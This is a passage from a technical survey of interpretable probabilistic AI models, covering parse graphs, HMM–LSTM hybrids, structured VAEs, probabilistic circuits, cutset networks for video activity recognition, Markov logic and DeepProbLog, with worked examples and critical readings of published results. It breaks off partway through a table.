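The And-Or graphs that the UCLA team used in DARPA's programme are grammars for scenes. An And node lists parts that occur together, such as a person's head, torso and arms. An Or node lists alternatives, such as sitting or standing. To interpret a video frame, the system chooses one alternative at each Or node, which produces a parse graph of that frame.

*Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (Akula, Todorovic and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses parse graphs to answer users' questions. An answer can cite the detection score of the node itself, its parts, or the larger structure it belongs to. Citing the larger structure allows the system to explain things that are not visible. For example, if a user asks why it reports a chair hidden behind a desk, it can reply that the person is in a sitting pose.

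Akula and colleagues collected 550 pairs of questions and explanations about videos of actions such as biking and diving, and asked 55 students to choose the right explanation for each question. They expected students to prefer the detection score for simple questions ("why does the model think the person is sitting?"). Only 23% did, while 46% preferred the explanation from the larger structure. This supports structured explanations over lists of scores, though it doesn't show whether the explanations helped the students.

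Two features of the study limit what it shows about the graph. The parse graphs were given, so the students' choices do not test whether the system had interpreted the videos correctly. Some of the favoured answers also involved no calculation with the graph. For "what if it is not X?" questions, 69% chose what the researchers call a counterfactual explanation. In their example, the system is asked what would follow if the person had no head, and it replies by asking whether a person can exist without one. A conditional query would instead remove the head from the evidence and recompute the probability of a person. The paper also reports these preferences inconsistently, crediting common-sense explanations in the text with several wins that the table lists under counterfactual ones.

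### Hidden Markov models and recurrent networks

In the arrangements so far, people chose the variables and their names, but a hidden Markov model learns its own. It describes a sequence, such as text, as moving through a small number of hidden states. One table gives the probability of each next state given the current one, and another gives the probability of each character in each state. To predict the next character, the model multiplies its current state probabilities by both tables in turn.

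Krakovna (2016), in *Building Interpretable Models*, combined such models with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. In her main design, the hidden Markov model learns first. Its state probabilities then enter the final layer alongside the LSTM's summary, so the LSTM only has to learn what the simpler model misses. On the source code of the Linux kernel, she measured the average log-likelihood of the next character, where values closer to zero are better:

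| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, 20 states | 2,000 | −2.55 |
| LSTM, 10 numbers | 2,830 | −2.17 |
| Hybrid, 10 numbers and 20 states | 4,830 | −2.07 |
| LSTM, 15 numbers | 4,845 | −2.03 |

The hybrid beat an LSTM with a summary of the same length, but Krakovna concluded that the two perform about equally when they have the same number of parameters. Krakovna also argued that the hybrid's extra parameters are easier to interpret because each connects one state to one character.

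She coloured the text by its most likely state to find out what the states meant. On Shakespeare, one state marked spaces, another marked punctuation and the ends of words, and a third picked up some vowels. Decision trees that predicted each of the LSTM's numbers from the preceding characters were about as large as before, although she had hoped the numbers would become simpler once the other model handled part of the prediction. The readable states explain only some of each prediction, because the final layer adds the contributions of both parts.

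The results on heartbeat recordings were mixed. For one patient, the largest LSTM scored −0.16 and the matching hybrid only −0.28, but small hybrids did better than small LSTMs for another patient. Krakovna also fitted a hidden Markov model post hoc to a trained LSTM's summaries. On Shakespeare, this model predicted text worse than one of the same size trained directly on the text (−2.74 against −2.50), so it was a poor guide to what the LSTM had learned.

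### Structured variational autoencoders

Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues (2016), in *Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference*, applied the idea of hidden states to video. In their structured variational autoencoder, a graphical model describes how hidden variables change over time, and a neural network generates each frame from their values. A second network scores the possible hidden values for each frame, and the graphical model combines the scores from all the frames.

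Suppose one hidden variable describes a mouse's posture on a numerical scale. The graph predicts a value of 2 with variance 1 from the previous frame, and the network estimates 4 with variance 3 from the current frame. Weighting each value by the inverse of its variance gives (2 × 1 + 4 × ⅓) / (1 + ⅓) = 2.5, with variance 0.75. If the current frame is missing, the system omits the network's term and keeps the prediction of 2. Zhao and Linderman (2023), in *Revisiting Structured Variational Autoencoders*, used this property in training by hiding up to 40% of a sequence, so the model had to learn how the hidden variables change. They attribute the design's limited uptake to the difficulty of computing gradients through the graph's calculations. Their modern version ran nearly ten times faster than the quicker recurrent alternatives and predicted more accurately, especially on noisy data.

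Johnson and colleagues fitted a version with 30 hidden action states to 288,000 frames of depth video from eight mice. They illustrate the states with clips that look like natural units of behaviour, and caption one of them "Fall from rear". The researchers added this caption after watching the clips, since the model represents each state only by a number, its typical movements and the probabilities of what comes next.

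That is enough for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether a drug changes how often one state follows another, but not for a user who wants to ask questions in their own terms. For example, a user can't ask whether the mouse would still count as rearing with its forepaws on the floor, because no variable in the graph represents forepaws. A graph with named variables can answer such questions with a conditional query. The same calculations work on unnamed variables, but someone has to work out what the variables mean before the results explain anything. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) builds a Bayesian network over the hidden features of a trained network and can find the most likely output given a feature's value, but how much this explains depends on how meaningful the feature is.

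### Why exact answers become expensive

Every query in the retinopathy example took a few lines of arithmetic. With more variables, the number of combinations of values grows exponentially, and for some graphs no known method avoids this growth.

Computing Z is NP-hard because graphical models can encode logic puzzles. Given a formula of true-or-false variables made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", we can build a random field that scores each clause 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if not. The product of the scores is 1 for a solution and 0 for anything else, so Z, the sum of these products over all assignments, is the number of solutions. A method that computed Z quickly for every graph would therefore also reveal whether any such formula has a solution. This problem, 3-SAT, is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem intractable.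 Computing marginals is also NP-hard, because a fast method for either marginals or Z yields one for the other. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, note that even approximate answers are NP-hard in the worst case.

Some graphs can be much easier. Suppose a random field divides a photograph into a 20 by 20 grid and labels each of the 400 squares "road" or "not road", with links between neighbours. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible labellings, or about 10¹²⁰. But a square affects distant ones only through its neighbours, so a program can sweep across the grid and keep a table for only the squares on the boundary between the finished part and the rest. The largest table covers 21 squares and has 2²¹ (about two million) entries, which a laptop handles easily.

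The treewidth of a graph is one less than the number of variables in the largest table under the best possible order. It is 1 for a chain or a tree and 20 for this grid. The computation required by the standard exact method grows modestly with the number of variables but exponentially with treewidth. A 40 by 40 grid needs tables of about two trillion entries, and a 20 by 20 grid with ten labels per square needs 10²¹. Large graphs with many random links are worse because their treewidth grows in proportion to the number of variables, according to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012).

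Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that no other property of a graph can make exact answers quick to compute when treewidth is high, if the method has to work for every choice of scores. They also derived sharper limits from the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Those limits are no longer supported, because OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that also counts solutions. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that algorithm, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another. The refutation does not affect NP-hardness, and it will not make explanations faster to compute. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

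A designer can limit the treewidth from the start. *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that this does little harm on real data and may improve predictions on new cases. Probabilistic circuits are another kind of model designed to guarantee exact answers.

### What approximation does to an explanation

When exact calculation is too slow, systems approximate, and the errors can affect the explanation without anyone noticing. In belief propagation, a common method, each variable repeatedly passes its neighbours a summary of the evidence it has received from elsewhere. The result is exact on a tree, but on a graph with loops, evidence can return to the variable it came from and be counted again.

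Suppose three squares of the photograph are each linked to the other two, with pair scores of 3 when two labels agree and 1 when they differ. The network gives odds of 4 to 1 that the first square is road and has no evidence about the others. The exact probability that the first square is road is 0.80, since its neighbours add no evidence, but belief propagation converges to 0.85. The explanation would present the first square's own evidence as support from its neighbours.

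Variational methods replace the true distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. *Probabilistic Models with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) credits them with making it possible to include deep networks in probabilistic models. The simplest family treats all variables as independent, which can make the result overconfident. The blurred sign from earlier, for example, is equally likely to be a red octagon or a blue circle. The usual measure of closeness rules out any approximation that gives some probability to an impossible combination, such as a red circle, so the method has to assign a probability of 1 to one of the two signs when the correct probability for each is one half.

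Structured variational autoencoders use richer families of distributions, but their inference is still approximate. *Unbiased Learning of Deep Generative Models with Structured Discrete Representations* (2023) explains that the neural network linking hidden variables to images makes exact inference intractable, even when the graph is simple. In models like the one for mouse video, the approximation also treats the action state and the continuous posture variables as independent, so its estimate of their joint uncertainty can be wrong.

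Another option is to train a neural network to do the graph's calculations. *Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (2018) found that this worked on small graphs of yes-or-no variables and carried over to somewhat larger ones. However, it makes the model harder to explain, because it puts a black box inside the part that people were supposed to read. Even ordinary belief propagation can be hard to follow on a large graph, so *Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (2019) extracts a small graph of the most prominent variables that roughly reproduces the result, as a post hoc explanation.

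When inference is approximate, an explanation can describe the computation accurately and still be wrong about the model. If the system reports 0.85 for the square of road, a record of the messages shows exactly how it got that number, but working through the scores by hand gives 0.80.

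## Probabilistic circuits that answer explanation queries exactly

A probabilistic circuit avoids such errors by computing a joint probability distribution through a network of additions and multiplications. Each leaf checks whether one variable has a particular value, such as whether the shape is a circle, and outputs 1 if it does and 0 if not. A product node multiplies the outputs of the nodes below it, while a sum node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the results. The top node outputs the probability of the combination of values entered at the leaves.

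### Why one pass is enough

The small table in the road-sign recogniser is a simple circuit. To show how such a circuit works, Chen and colleagues use two attributes, A₁ and A₂, and an answer Y, each of which can be 0 or 1. Their example has three rules, to which the table below adds invented weights:

| Rule | A₁ | A₂ | Y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
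| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Each rule is a product node connected to three leaves, and a single sum node adds up the weighted rules. If we enter A₁ = 0, A₂ = 1 and Y = 1, only rule 3 outputs 1, so the circuit returns 0.2.

The marginal probability that A₂ = 1 is a sum over all four combinations of A₁ and Y, but the circuit can compute it in one pass without enumerating them. We set both leaves for A₁ and both leaves for Y to 1, and enter A₂ = 1 as usual. Rule 1 then outputs 0 and the other two rules output 1, so the result is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A conditional probability takes two passes. For the probability that Y = 1 given A₁ = 0, the first pass gives 0.2 for both facts together, the second gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for A₁ = 0 alone, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.29.

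This shortcut relies on two properties of the circuit's structure:

- **Decomposability.** The nodes below a product node never share a variable.
- **Smoothness.** The nodes below a sum node all cover the same variables.

Decomposability allows us to sum over each variable separately and then multiply. Suppose a product node violated decomposability by multiplying two copies of the same sum, 0.5 × (A₁ = 0) + 0.5 × (A₁ = 1). The node outputs 0.25 for either value of A₁, so the correct total is 0.5. But setting all the leaves to 1 gives 1 × 1 = 1, because the pass also counts the impossible cases where A₁ is 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. Without smoothness, rule 3 could leave out A₁. The rule would then apply to both values of A₁, so its weight should count twice in the total, but a single pass counts it once.

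The computation in each pass is proportional to the number of connections. A circuit for three rules over 20 yes-or-no variables needs 63 connections, while a full table would have about a million rows. Circuits can also have many layers and reuse nodes, so they can represent far more than a short list of rules.

### Finding the most probable combination

The most probable assignment is harder to find than a marginal. Replacing each addition in the circuit with a maximum can give the wrong answer. Suppose a sum node combines two groups of road signs with equal weight. The first group is 60% octagons and 40% circles, and the second is 55% triangles and 45% circles. Circles are the most common shape overall, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.425. The modified circuit returns "octagon" because octagons make the largest contribution from any single group, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

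The problem disappears in selective circuits, where at most one input to each sum node is above zero for any complete combination of values. The three-rule circuit is selective because no combination matches two rules. According to Chen and colleagues, the restriction limits what a circuit can represent.

### Cutset networks

Cutset networks, the decision trees with small graphical models at their ends, satisfy all three conditions. Each question in the tree asks for the value of one variable, and each branch has a probability. At the end of each path is a tree-shaped Bayesian network, in which every variable has at most one arrow pointing to it, and which covers the variables the path has not asked about. The probability of a complete combination x is:

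P(x) = (product of the branch probabilities on the path x follows) × T(remaining values)

T is the Bayesian network at the end of that path. In an invented example about cooking videos, the tree first tests whether the person is cutting something (yes, with probability 0.7) and then whether they are at the sink (no, with probability 0.92). Here T has an arrow from "cutting board" to "carrot", and gives a probability of 0.9 for the board and 0.6 for a carrot if there is a board. The probability of cutting a carrot on a board away from the sink is therefore 0.7 × 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35.

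In circuit terms, each question is a sum node, and any given case follows only one of its branches. This makes the circuit selective, so computing either marginals or most probable assignments takes time proportional to its size. Different paths can also end in different Bayesian networks. Roy, Nourani and colleagues point out in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos*, an earlier overview of their project, that a cutset network can therefore stay compact even when an ordinary graphical model of the same distribution would have high treewidth.

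The learning algorithm grows the tree from the top:

1. If few training examples remain, or the tree has reached its maximum depth, stop and fit a tree-shaped Bayesian network to the remaining variables.
2. Otherwise, choose the variable that carries the most information about the others and make it the next question.
3. Split the examples by their answer, and give each branch a probability equal to its share of them.
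4. Repeat from step 1 on each branch, leaving out the variable just used.

Steps 1 and 2 both use mutual information, which measures how far two variables are from being independent:

I(A, B) = Σ P(a, b) × log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The mutual information of two variables is a sum over all pairs of their values, and it is zero if the variables are independent. Step 1 uses the Chow–Liu algorithm, which computes the mutual information of every pair of variables and finds the set of links with the highest total that connects all the variables without forming a loop. Step 2 adds up each variable's mutual information with all the others and picks the variable with the highest total. Researchers choose the depth limit and the minimum number of examples that give the best predictions on held-out data.

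### Correcting the labels on a video

*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2023) describes the full hybrid that came out of the Texas team's work in DARPA's programme. Its neural part, a 22-layer image network called GoogLeNet, predicts which of 28 labels apply to each frame of a cooking video. The labels include actions such as "cut", objects such as "carrot" and locations such as "sink". The interpretable part treats these predictions as noisy sensor readings and infers the true labels from them.

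For this purpose, Roy and colleagues changed the cutset network so that its branch probabilities depend on the frame. A small classifier, such as a logistic regression, replaces each fixed probability and computes a new one from GoogLeNet's labels. The "cut" branch might get a probability of 0.95 in a frame where GoogLeNet's labels are cutting and carrot, and 0.1 in a frame where the only label is fridge. Once the classifiers have run, the result is an ordinary cutset network for that frame, and its answers are exact. It is harder to read than a fixed network because the probabilities at its branches change from frame to frame, even though the questions stay the same, and because the classifiers can also be random forests or neural networks if these predict better.

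This static version treats every frame separately. The dynamic version also uses the true labels of the previous frame, since people rarely switch activity from one frame to the next:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × Πₜ P(yₜ | xₜ, yₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ stands for GoogLeNet's labels for frame t and yₜ for the true labels, and the product runs from the second frame to the last. The formula passes information only forwards, so if a hand hides the carrot in one frame and moves away in the next, the clearer frame cannot help correct the earlier frame's labels.

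Modeling how labels change over time also makes exact answers require too much computation. The system never observes the true labels of the previous frame, so it would have to sum over up to 2²⁸ combinations of them, or about 270 million. Roy and colleagues instead use a sampling method called particle filtering. The system draws a combination of labels for the first frame, uses it to draw one for the second, and continues to the end of the video. It bases its answers on 100 such runs. If it estimated probabilities by counting runs, an estimate near 0.5 would typically be off by about 0.05. For single labels, it can get a more accurate estimate by computing the exact probability within each run and averaging the results. The full system's explanations are therefore estimates, even though each cutset network inside it answers queries exactly.

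A user asks a question such as "Did the person cut a carrot?". The system has already grouped consecutive frames with the same most likely labels into segments, and it answers yes if the top activity in any segment matches. It then offers three kinds of explanation:

- the matching segments of the video
- a ranked list of likely activities, such as cutting a carrot on a cutting board, cutting a carrot on a plate, and cutting an orange on a plate
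- a probability for each component, such as 100% for "cut" and 60% for "carrot"

If nothing matches, the system answers no and shows near misses, such as the person taking a peeler out of the drawer instead of a knife. Because the answer depends only on the top-ranked activity in each segment, the system would also answer no about an activity that ranked a close second in every segment. In a study of 80 people, those who saw the explanations answered such questions faster and more accurately.

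Roy and colleagues measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels in both the predicted and the true set by the number in either. Predicting "cut, orange, board" when the truth is "cut, carrot, board" scores 2/4 = 0.5.

| Test videos | GoogLeNet alone | Static cutset network | Dynamic cutset network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (3 videos) | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Laboratory work (1 video) | 0.630 | 0.756 | 0.831 |

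The interpretable part made almost no difference on cooking videos but helped a lot on the laboratory video, perhaps because that video had 57 labels and many similar-looking tubes and bottles, which left GoogLeNet with more mistakes to correct. The laboratory result comes from only one video, and its 11,743 frames provide much less evidence than the same number of separate photographs because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

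The comparison with the dynamic version is also uneven, because GoogLeNet classifies one frame at a time. Averaging its predictions over neighbouring frames might have produced some of the same gain, but Roy and colleagues did not test this. The static version is a fairer comparison, since it has no more information about each frame than GoogLeNet. Its gain of 0.126 on the laboratory video is the best evidence that modelling how labels occur together can correct a network's mistakes. A stronger network would leave fewer mistakes to correct. Roy and colleagues expect their method to work with newer networks, but leave that for future work.

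The reported share of wrong labels also fell at each step on both datasets. For GoogLeNet on cooking videos, it is 0.139, or about four of the 28 labels in an average frame. That is hard to reconcile with a Jaccard index of 0.861, so the Jaccard scores are safer to rely on.

### How a Neural Probabilistic Circuit learns

In Chen and colleagues' Neural Probabilistic Circuit, the circuit models the attributes and the answer, and makes the prediction itself instead of correcting the network's labels. Training has three stages.

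In the first, the network learns to recognise the attributes. Road signs in the dataset have 26 possible symbols but only three colours, so errors on symbols would tend to dominate training. To prevent this, the researchers divide each attribute's error by the logarithm of its number of values.

In the second stage, Chen and colleagues build the circuit in one of two ways. The LearnSPN algorithm can learn it from a table of the attributes and answers in the training data. If some columns look independent of the rest, the algorithm separates them with a product node. Otherwise it groups the rows into clusters of similar cases and puts a sum node above the clusters. It repeats these steps until each piece contains a single variable, and a second algorithm then tunes the weights. The clusters have no names, so a reader has to work out what each sum node in a learned circuit stands for. Chen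 and colleagues add that LearnSPN can produce more nodes than necessary, which slows the system.

The other way is to write the circuit as a list of rules, like the three-rule example. Chen and colleagues describe these rules as predefined by humans, but all of them came from counts in the training data, as did the rows of the road-sign table. Comparing the two circuits therefore mostly tests two ways of learning from data, and provides little evidence about the value of human expertise.

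The third stage trains the system on the final answers. The method can update both the network and the circuit, but the researchers kept the circuit fixed in their experiments because they found this faster and more accurate. On animal photographs, this stage raised the learned circuit's accuracy from 68.5% to 87.3%. All of the improvement therefore came from changes in the network's attribute probabilities, which this stage does not check against the attribute labels.

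### Accuracy on four tasks

Chen and colleagues compared the hybrid with a plain network and with a concept bottleneck that uses a weighted sum:

| Task | Plain network | Concept bottleneck | Hybrid, learned circuit | Hybrid, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Road signs | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 37.0% | 16.6% | 33.7% | 31.7% |
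| Animals (AwA2) | 93.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |

On digits and road signs, the hybrid and the plain network differ by about as much as results vary between training runs, so the two are tied. The face task is to assign each photograph to one of 127 groups, defined by combinations of eight features such as "smiling" and "wavy hair". This is hard even for the plain network. The hybrid does about twice as well as the bottleneck, which suggests that a weighted sum is poorly suited to answers that depend on exact combinations.

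Another difference is that a face or an animal, unlike a road sign, can have several values for one attribute. A zebra is both black and white, so its colour label is 0.5 for each. The circuit treats these numbers as uncertainty between a black animal and a white one, and loses the fact that the two colours occur together. This breaks the assumption that the attributes contain everything relevant to the answer, and may explain part of the gap to the plain network.

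The rules did much worse than the learned circuit on animals, with an accuracy of 23.5% against 68.5% before the final training stage. Chen and colleagues argue that the rules were too crude, citing the slightly lower average probability they gave the test data. That difference was less than 1%, which is weak evidence that crude rules caused such a large gap. On faces, the rules gave the test data a slightly higher average probability than the learned circuit but were still less accurate, so average probability is evidently a poor guide to how well a circuit will predict.

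### Why the explanation takes brute force

To find the most probable explanation for an answer y, the hybrid needs the combination a with the largest value of:

P(y | a) × Πₖ P(aₖ | x)

Chen and colleagues find the most probable explanation by trying every combination of attribute values. The circuits they learn are not generally selective, so a single pass cannot find the maximum, but they had few enough attributes to search exhaustively. There are 100 combinations for the digits, 108 for faces, 3,120 for road signs and 3,402 for animals.

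A selective circuit would not fully solve the problem. The circuit computes joint probabilities, so to get P(y | a) the system has to divide the probability of y and a together by the probability of a alone. It has to do this separately for every combination of attributes, which prevents it from pushing the calculation down to the leaves. Prediction has the same difficulty because it sums these terms over all combinations. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, calculate that the work grows with the size of the circuit multiplied by the number of combinations. At the sizes tested, the explanation takes almost no extra computation, since the system has already computed every term and only needs to keep the largest. But the number of terms multiplies with every added attribute, which makes the hybrid as a whole intractable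 even though the circuit is tractable.

Treating the network as a noisy sensor would avoid this extra computation. The system would divide the network's probability for each attribute value by how common that value is, enter the results at the circuit's leaves, and compute an answer's score in one pass. This would require assuming that the evidence in the photograph for each attribute depends only on that attribute.

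The most probable explanation matched the true attributes for close to 100% of correct answers, except with the rules on animals. The test is lenient for attributes with several values, since "white" counts as a match for a zebra's color.

### Explaining a wrong answer

The hybrid explains a wrong answer by finding changes to the network's attribute probabilities that would have corrected it. It makes 100 small adjustments to these probabilities, each in the direction that most increases the probability of the right answer. In one digit example, the system gave a sum of 11, and changing the second digit from 4 to 9 produced the correct sum of 16. In an animal example, raising the probability of "brown" changed the answer from "horse" to "deer". These adjustments corrected most errors on digits and road signs but fewer on faces and animals.

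The search requires the right answer as an input, so developers can use it to study known errors, but it can't warn users about new ones. It also doesn't look for the smallest change that would correct the prediction. Chen and colleagues define the explanation as the set of attribute probabilities that makes the right answer most likely, with no penalty for moving far from the network's output. The best solution under that definition always sets every probability to 0 or 1, and it is the same for every photograph with the same right answer. For a 30 km/h sign, it could be "red, circle, text, 30" even if the photograph was blurred or the network misread it. Explanations differ between photographs only because the search starts from the network's output and stops after a fixed number of steps. A version for users would need to penalise large changes.

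### The error bound

Chen and colleagues measure each error by adding up the absolute differences in probability between two distributions and halving the total, which gives a number from 0 to 1. Their bound, which relies on the same two assumptions as the scoring formula, is:

error of the hybrid ≤ Σₖ (error on attribute k) + 2 × (error of the circuit)

The proof replaces each half of the system with a perfect version, first the network and then the circuit. The prediction is an average of the circuit's answers, weighted by the probabilities of the combinations, and averaging cannot increase the distance between two sets of weights. Replacing the network therefore changes the prediction by no more than the network's error over whole combinations, which is at most the sum of its errors on the separate attributes. When the circuit is replaced too, its error counts twice because P(y | a) is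 a ratio, and both the joint probability in the numerator and the attribute probability in the denominator can be wrong.

If the network's error is 0.01 on each of four attributes and the circuit's error is 0.02, the hybrid's error is at most 0.08. The bound's usefulness depends on the task. Chen and colleagues measured attribute errors in a similar model that had a weighted sum in place of the circuit. The average error per attribute was 0.0007 on road signs, so the network would contribute about 0.003 to the bound. On faces, the average was 0.176 for each of five attributes, which adds up to 0.88 before including the circuit's error. The maximum possible error is 1, so the bound is almost useless for faces.

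### Attacks on the network

The averaging argument also applies to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a photograph's pixels so that the network misreads an attribute. Chen and Zhao prove that the hybrid's prediction can change by no more than the attribute probabilities do. A weighted sum gives no such guarantee, because large weights can magnify a small change. In their tests, the hybrid generally withstood attacks better than two designs without a circuit. But if an attack moves the network's probability for "red" from near certainty to near zero, the hybrid's prediction can change just as much.

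To deal with this, Chen and Zhao changed how the two halves combine. Suppose an attack makes the network label a no-entry sign (red, circle, slash) as blue. No sign in the data is a blue circle with a slash, so the original formula gives little support to "no entry". The new version assigns the unknown combination to the nearest known sign. It can correct one wrong attribute if the combinations for different answers differ in at least three attributes, and two if they differ in at least five. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to repair garbled messages.

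In a test on adding five handwritten digits, a strong attack on one digit reduced the original hybrid's accuracy to below 40%, while the new version stayed above 80%. The test used only sets of digits chosen so that any two sets with different sums differed in all five places. Most real tasks don't have such large differences between inputs with different answers. In ordinary addition, changing one digit changes the sum, and speed limit signs differ only in their numbers. In these cases the new version cannot correct errors. Even with a perfect network and circuit, its output may also differ from the true probabilities. Because it scores groups of combinations instead of single ones, its largest term no longer identifies one combination to serve as the explanation.

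On a selection of road signs that differed in at least three attributes, the new version did no better than the original, and under stronger attacks both lost most of their advantage over the other designs. An attack on one attribute also made the network less accurate on the others. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to predict one attribute from another. For instance, every diamond-shaped sign in the data is white, so a network could infer colour from shape. That would also undermine the explanations, since "white" would partly mean "diamond". Including attacked images in training reduced the problem.

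### Letting attributes depend on each other

All these versions assume that the attributes are independent given the photograph. The later causal hybrid by Chen and Zhao relaxes this for corrections by compiling its circuit from a causal graph. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, drops the assumption altogether by placing a small circuit between the network and the answer:

P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × Πⱼ P(cⱼ | k, x)

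This is a single sum node above several product nodes. Each product node represents a hidden class k, a typical combination of concepts, and the network supplies its weight πₖ(x) for each photograph. The blurred sign, for example, is either a red octagon or a blue circle. With one class for each possibility and a weight of 0.5 on both, the model gives a red circle a probability of zero, whereas the independent version gave it 0.25. If a person corrects the colour to red, Bayes' rule moves all the weight to the first class, and the shape becomes an octagon without a second correction. The update is exact and needs only one multiplication per class.

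Park's model identified the correct species in 72.4% of bird photographs, compared with 67.5% for a standard bottleneck and 69.9% for the best of the earlier methods for modelling dependence that Park reran. Its concept probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the gain over the standard bottleneck was under one percentage point.

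Park describes the hidden classes as types of appearance, separate from the answer. That may not hold for birds, whose usual concept labels describe the species, so a hidden class could stand for a group of species. A user can see which concepts are typical of a class, but the class has no name. Park computes the answer outside the circuit, from a weighted sum of the concepts. There is no shortcut for averaging over all combinations of concepts in this step, so the system estimates the answer from ten random samples per class. After a correction, the concept probabilities are exact, but the predicted species still depends on those samples.

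## Relational models and probabilistic logic programs fed by neural networks

The circuits and graphs described so far work from a fixed list of variables, such as the colour and shape of one road sign. This does not suit a bank looking for money laundering, because the evidence about an account includes the behaviour of the accounts it trades with, and the number of those varies. Relational models suit this case because one rule covers every account, and their explanations can include relations, as in "we flagged this account because two accounts linked to it launder money".

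### Probabilistic relational models

*Learning Probabilistic Relational Models* (Friedman, Getoor and colleagues, 1999) also opens with the example of money laundering. Most learning methods need a flat table with one row per person, so someone has to decide in advance which facts about a person's associates to include as columns. Friedman and colleagues instead learn directly from the database, building on a representation that Koller and Pfeffer published in 1998.

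The model starts from a schema, which lists the classes of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. In a blood-type example, the classes are Person and Blood Test. Each person has a mother, a father and two copies of a gene, and each test belongs to one person. A test's result depends on whether the sample was contaminated and on that person's two gene copies, and the same probability table applies to every test.

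Where the number of related objects varies, the model summarises them with a count, an average or a similar aggregate. An invented table for bank accounts might use a count:

| Senders of money to the account that launder | Probability that the account launders |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| One | 0.10 |
| Two or more | 0.40 |

These three numbers apply to an account with two senders as well as one with 200. For any particular bank, we can write out an ordinary Bayesian network with one variable per account and query it in the usual way. If we already know which attributes depend on which, we can learn the table just by counting. The last entry is the observed share of launderers among accounts with two or more laundering senders.

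However, the arrows of a Bayesian network can't form a loop. If two accounts send money to each other, each one's probability depends on the other's, and the model no longer defines a distribution. Friedman and colleagues found that having to avoid such loops makes learning the dependencies from data considerably harder than in an ordinary Bayesian network.

### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov Logic Networks*, avoid the problem by giving rules weights instead of directions. A Markov logic network is a list of logical rules, each with a weight, and it assigns a probability to every possible world x, meaning a complete list of which facts are true:

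P(x) = (1 / Z) × exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and nᵢ(x) is the number of instances of that rule that are true in x. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, as in a conditional random field.

Suppose a bank uses two rules. "An account is honest" has weight 3, and "two linked accounts are both honest or both dishonest" has weight 1.1. Account A is linked to two accounts that the bank knows are dishonest. If A is honest, one instance of the first rule is true and neither link satisfies the second, which gives exp(3) = 20.1. If A is dishonest, both links satisfy the second rule, which gives exp(2.2) = 9.0. The probability that A is dishonest is 9.0 / 29.1 = 0.31. Without any links it would be 0.05, and a link to a third dishonest account would raise it to 0.57. The prediction is easy to explain because each link to a dishonest account multiplies the odds that A is dishonest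 by exp(1.1), or about 3.

Markov logic allows rules that have many exceptions, such as Richardson and Domingos's example "friends of friends are friends". A world that breaks a rule is only less probable, whereas in ordinary logic one exception refutes a rule and a contradiction between two rules makes every statement provable. Markov logic can also handle accounts that send money to each other, and *Markov Logic* shows how to translate probabilistic relational models into Markov logic.

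Readers can no longer interpret the numbers directly. A table entry of 0.40 is a frequency that anyone can check against the records, but a weight of 1.1 does not correspond to any single frequency, because its effect on an account depends on the other rules and on the account's other links.

### Neural predicates in DeepProbLog

In the models above, the facts come from a database. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, let a neural network supply them. They started from ProbLog, a programming language for combining rules with uncertain facts. In one of their examples, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either sets off an alarm. Mary phones if the alarm rings and she hears it, which has probability 0.5. ProbLog computes the probability that Mary phones in four steps:

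1. **Ground the program.** Collect only the rule instances that the question depends on. Facts about John, another neighbour, drop out.
2. **Rewrite them as a formula.** Mary phones if she hears the alarm and there was a burglary or an earthquake.
3. **Compile the formula** into a circuit of sums and products, like those in the previous section.
4. **Evaluate the circuit** from the leaves upwards, which gives 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

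Each way of deriving the answer is a proof. This example has two, one through the burglary (0.05) and one through the earthquake (0.10). Adding their probabilities gives 0.15, which is too high because it counts a night with both events twice. Compiling the formula removes this double counting.

DeepProbLog adds neural predicates, which are facts whose probabilities come from a network. To add two handwritten digits, the network reads each image and outputs a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The program needs one more line, a rule that the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and X + Y = Z. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for two images:

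| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
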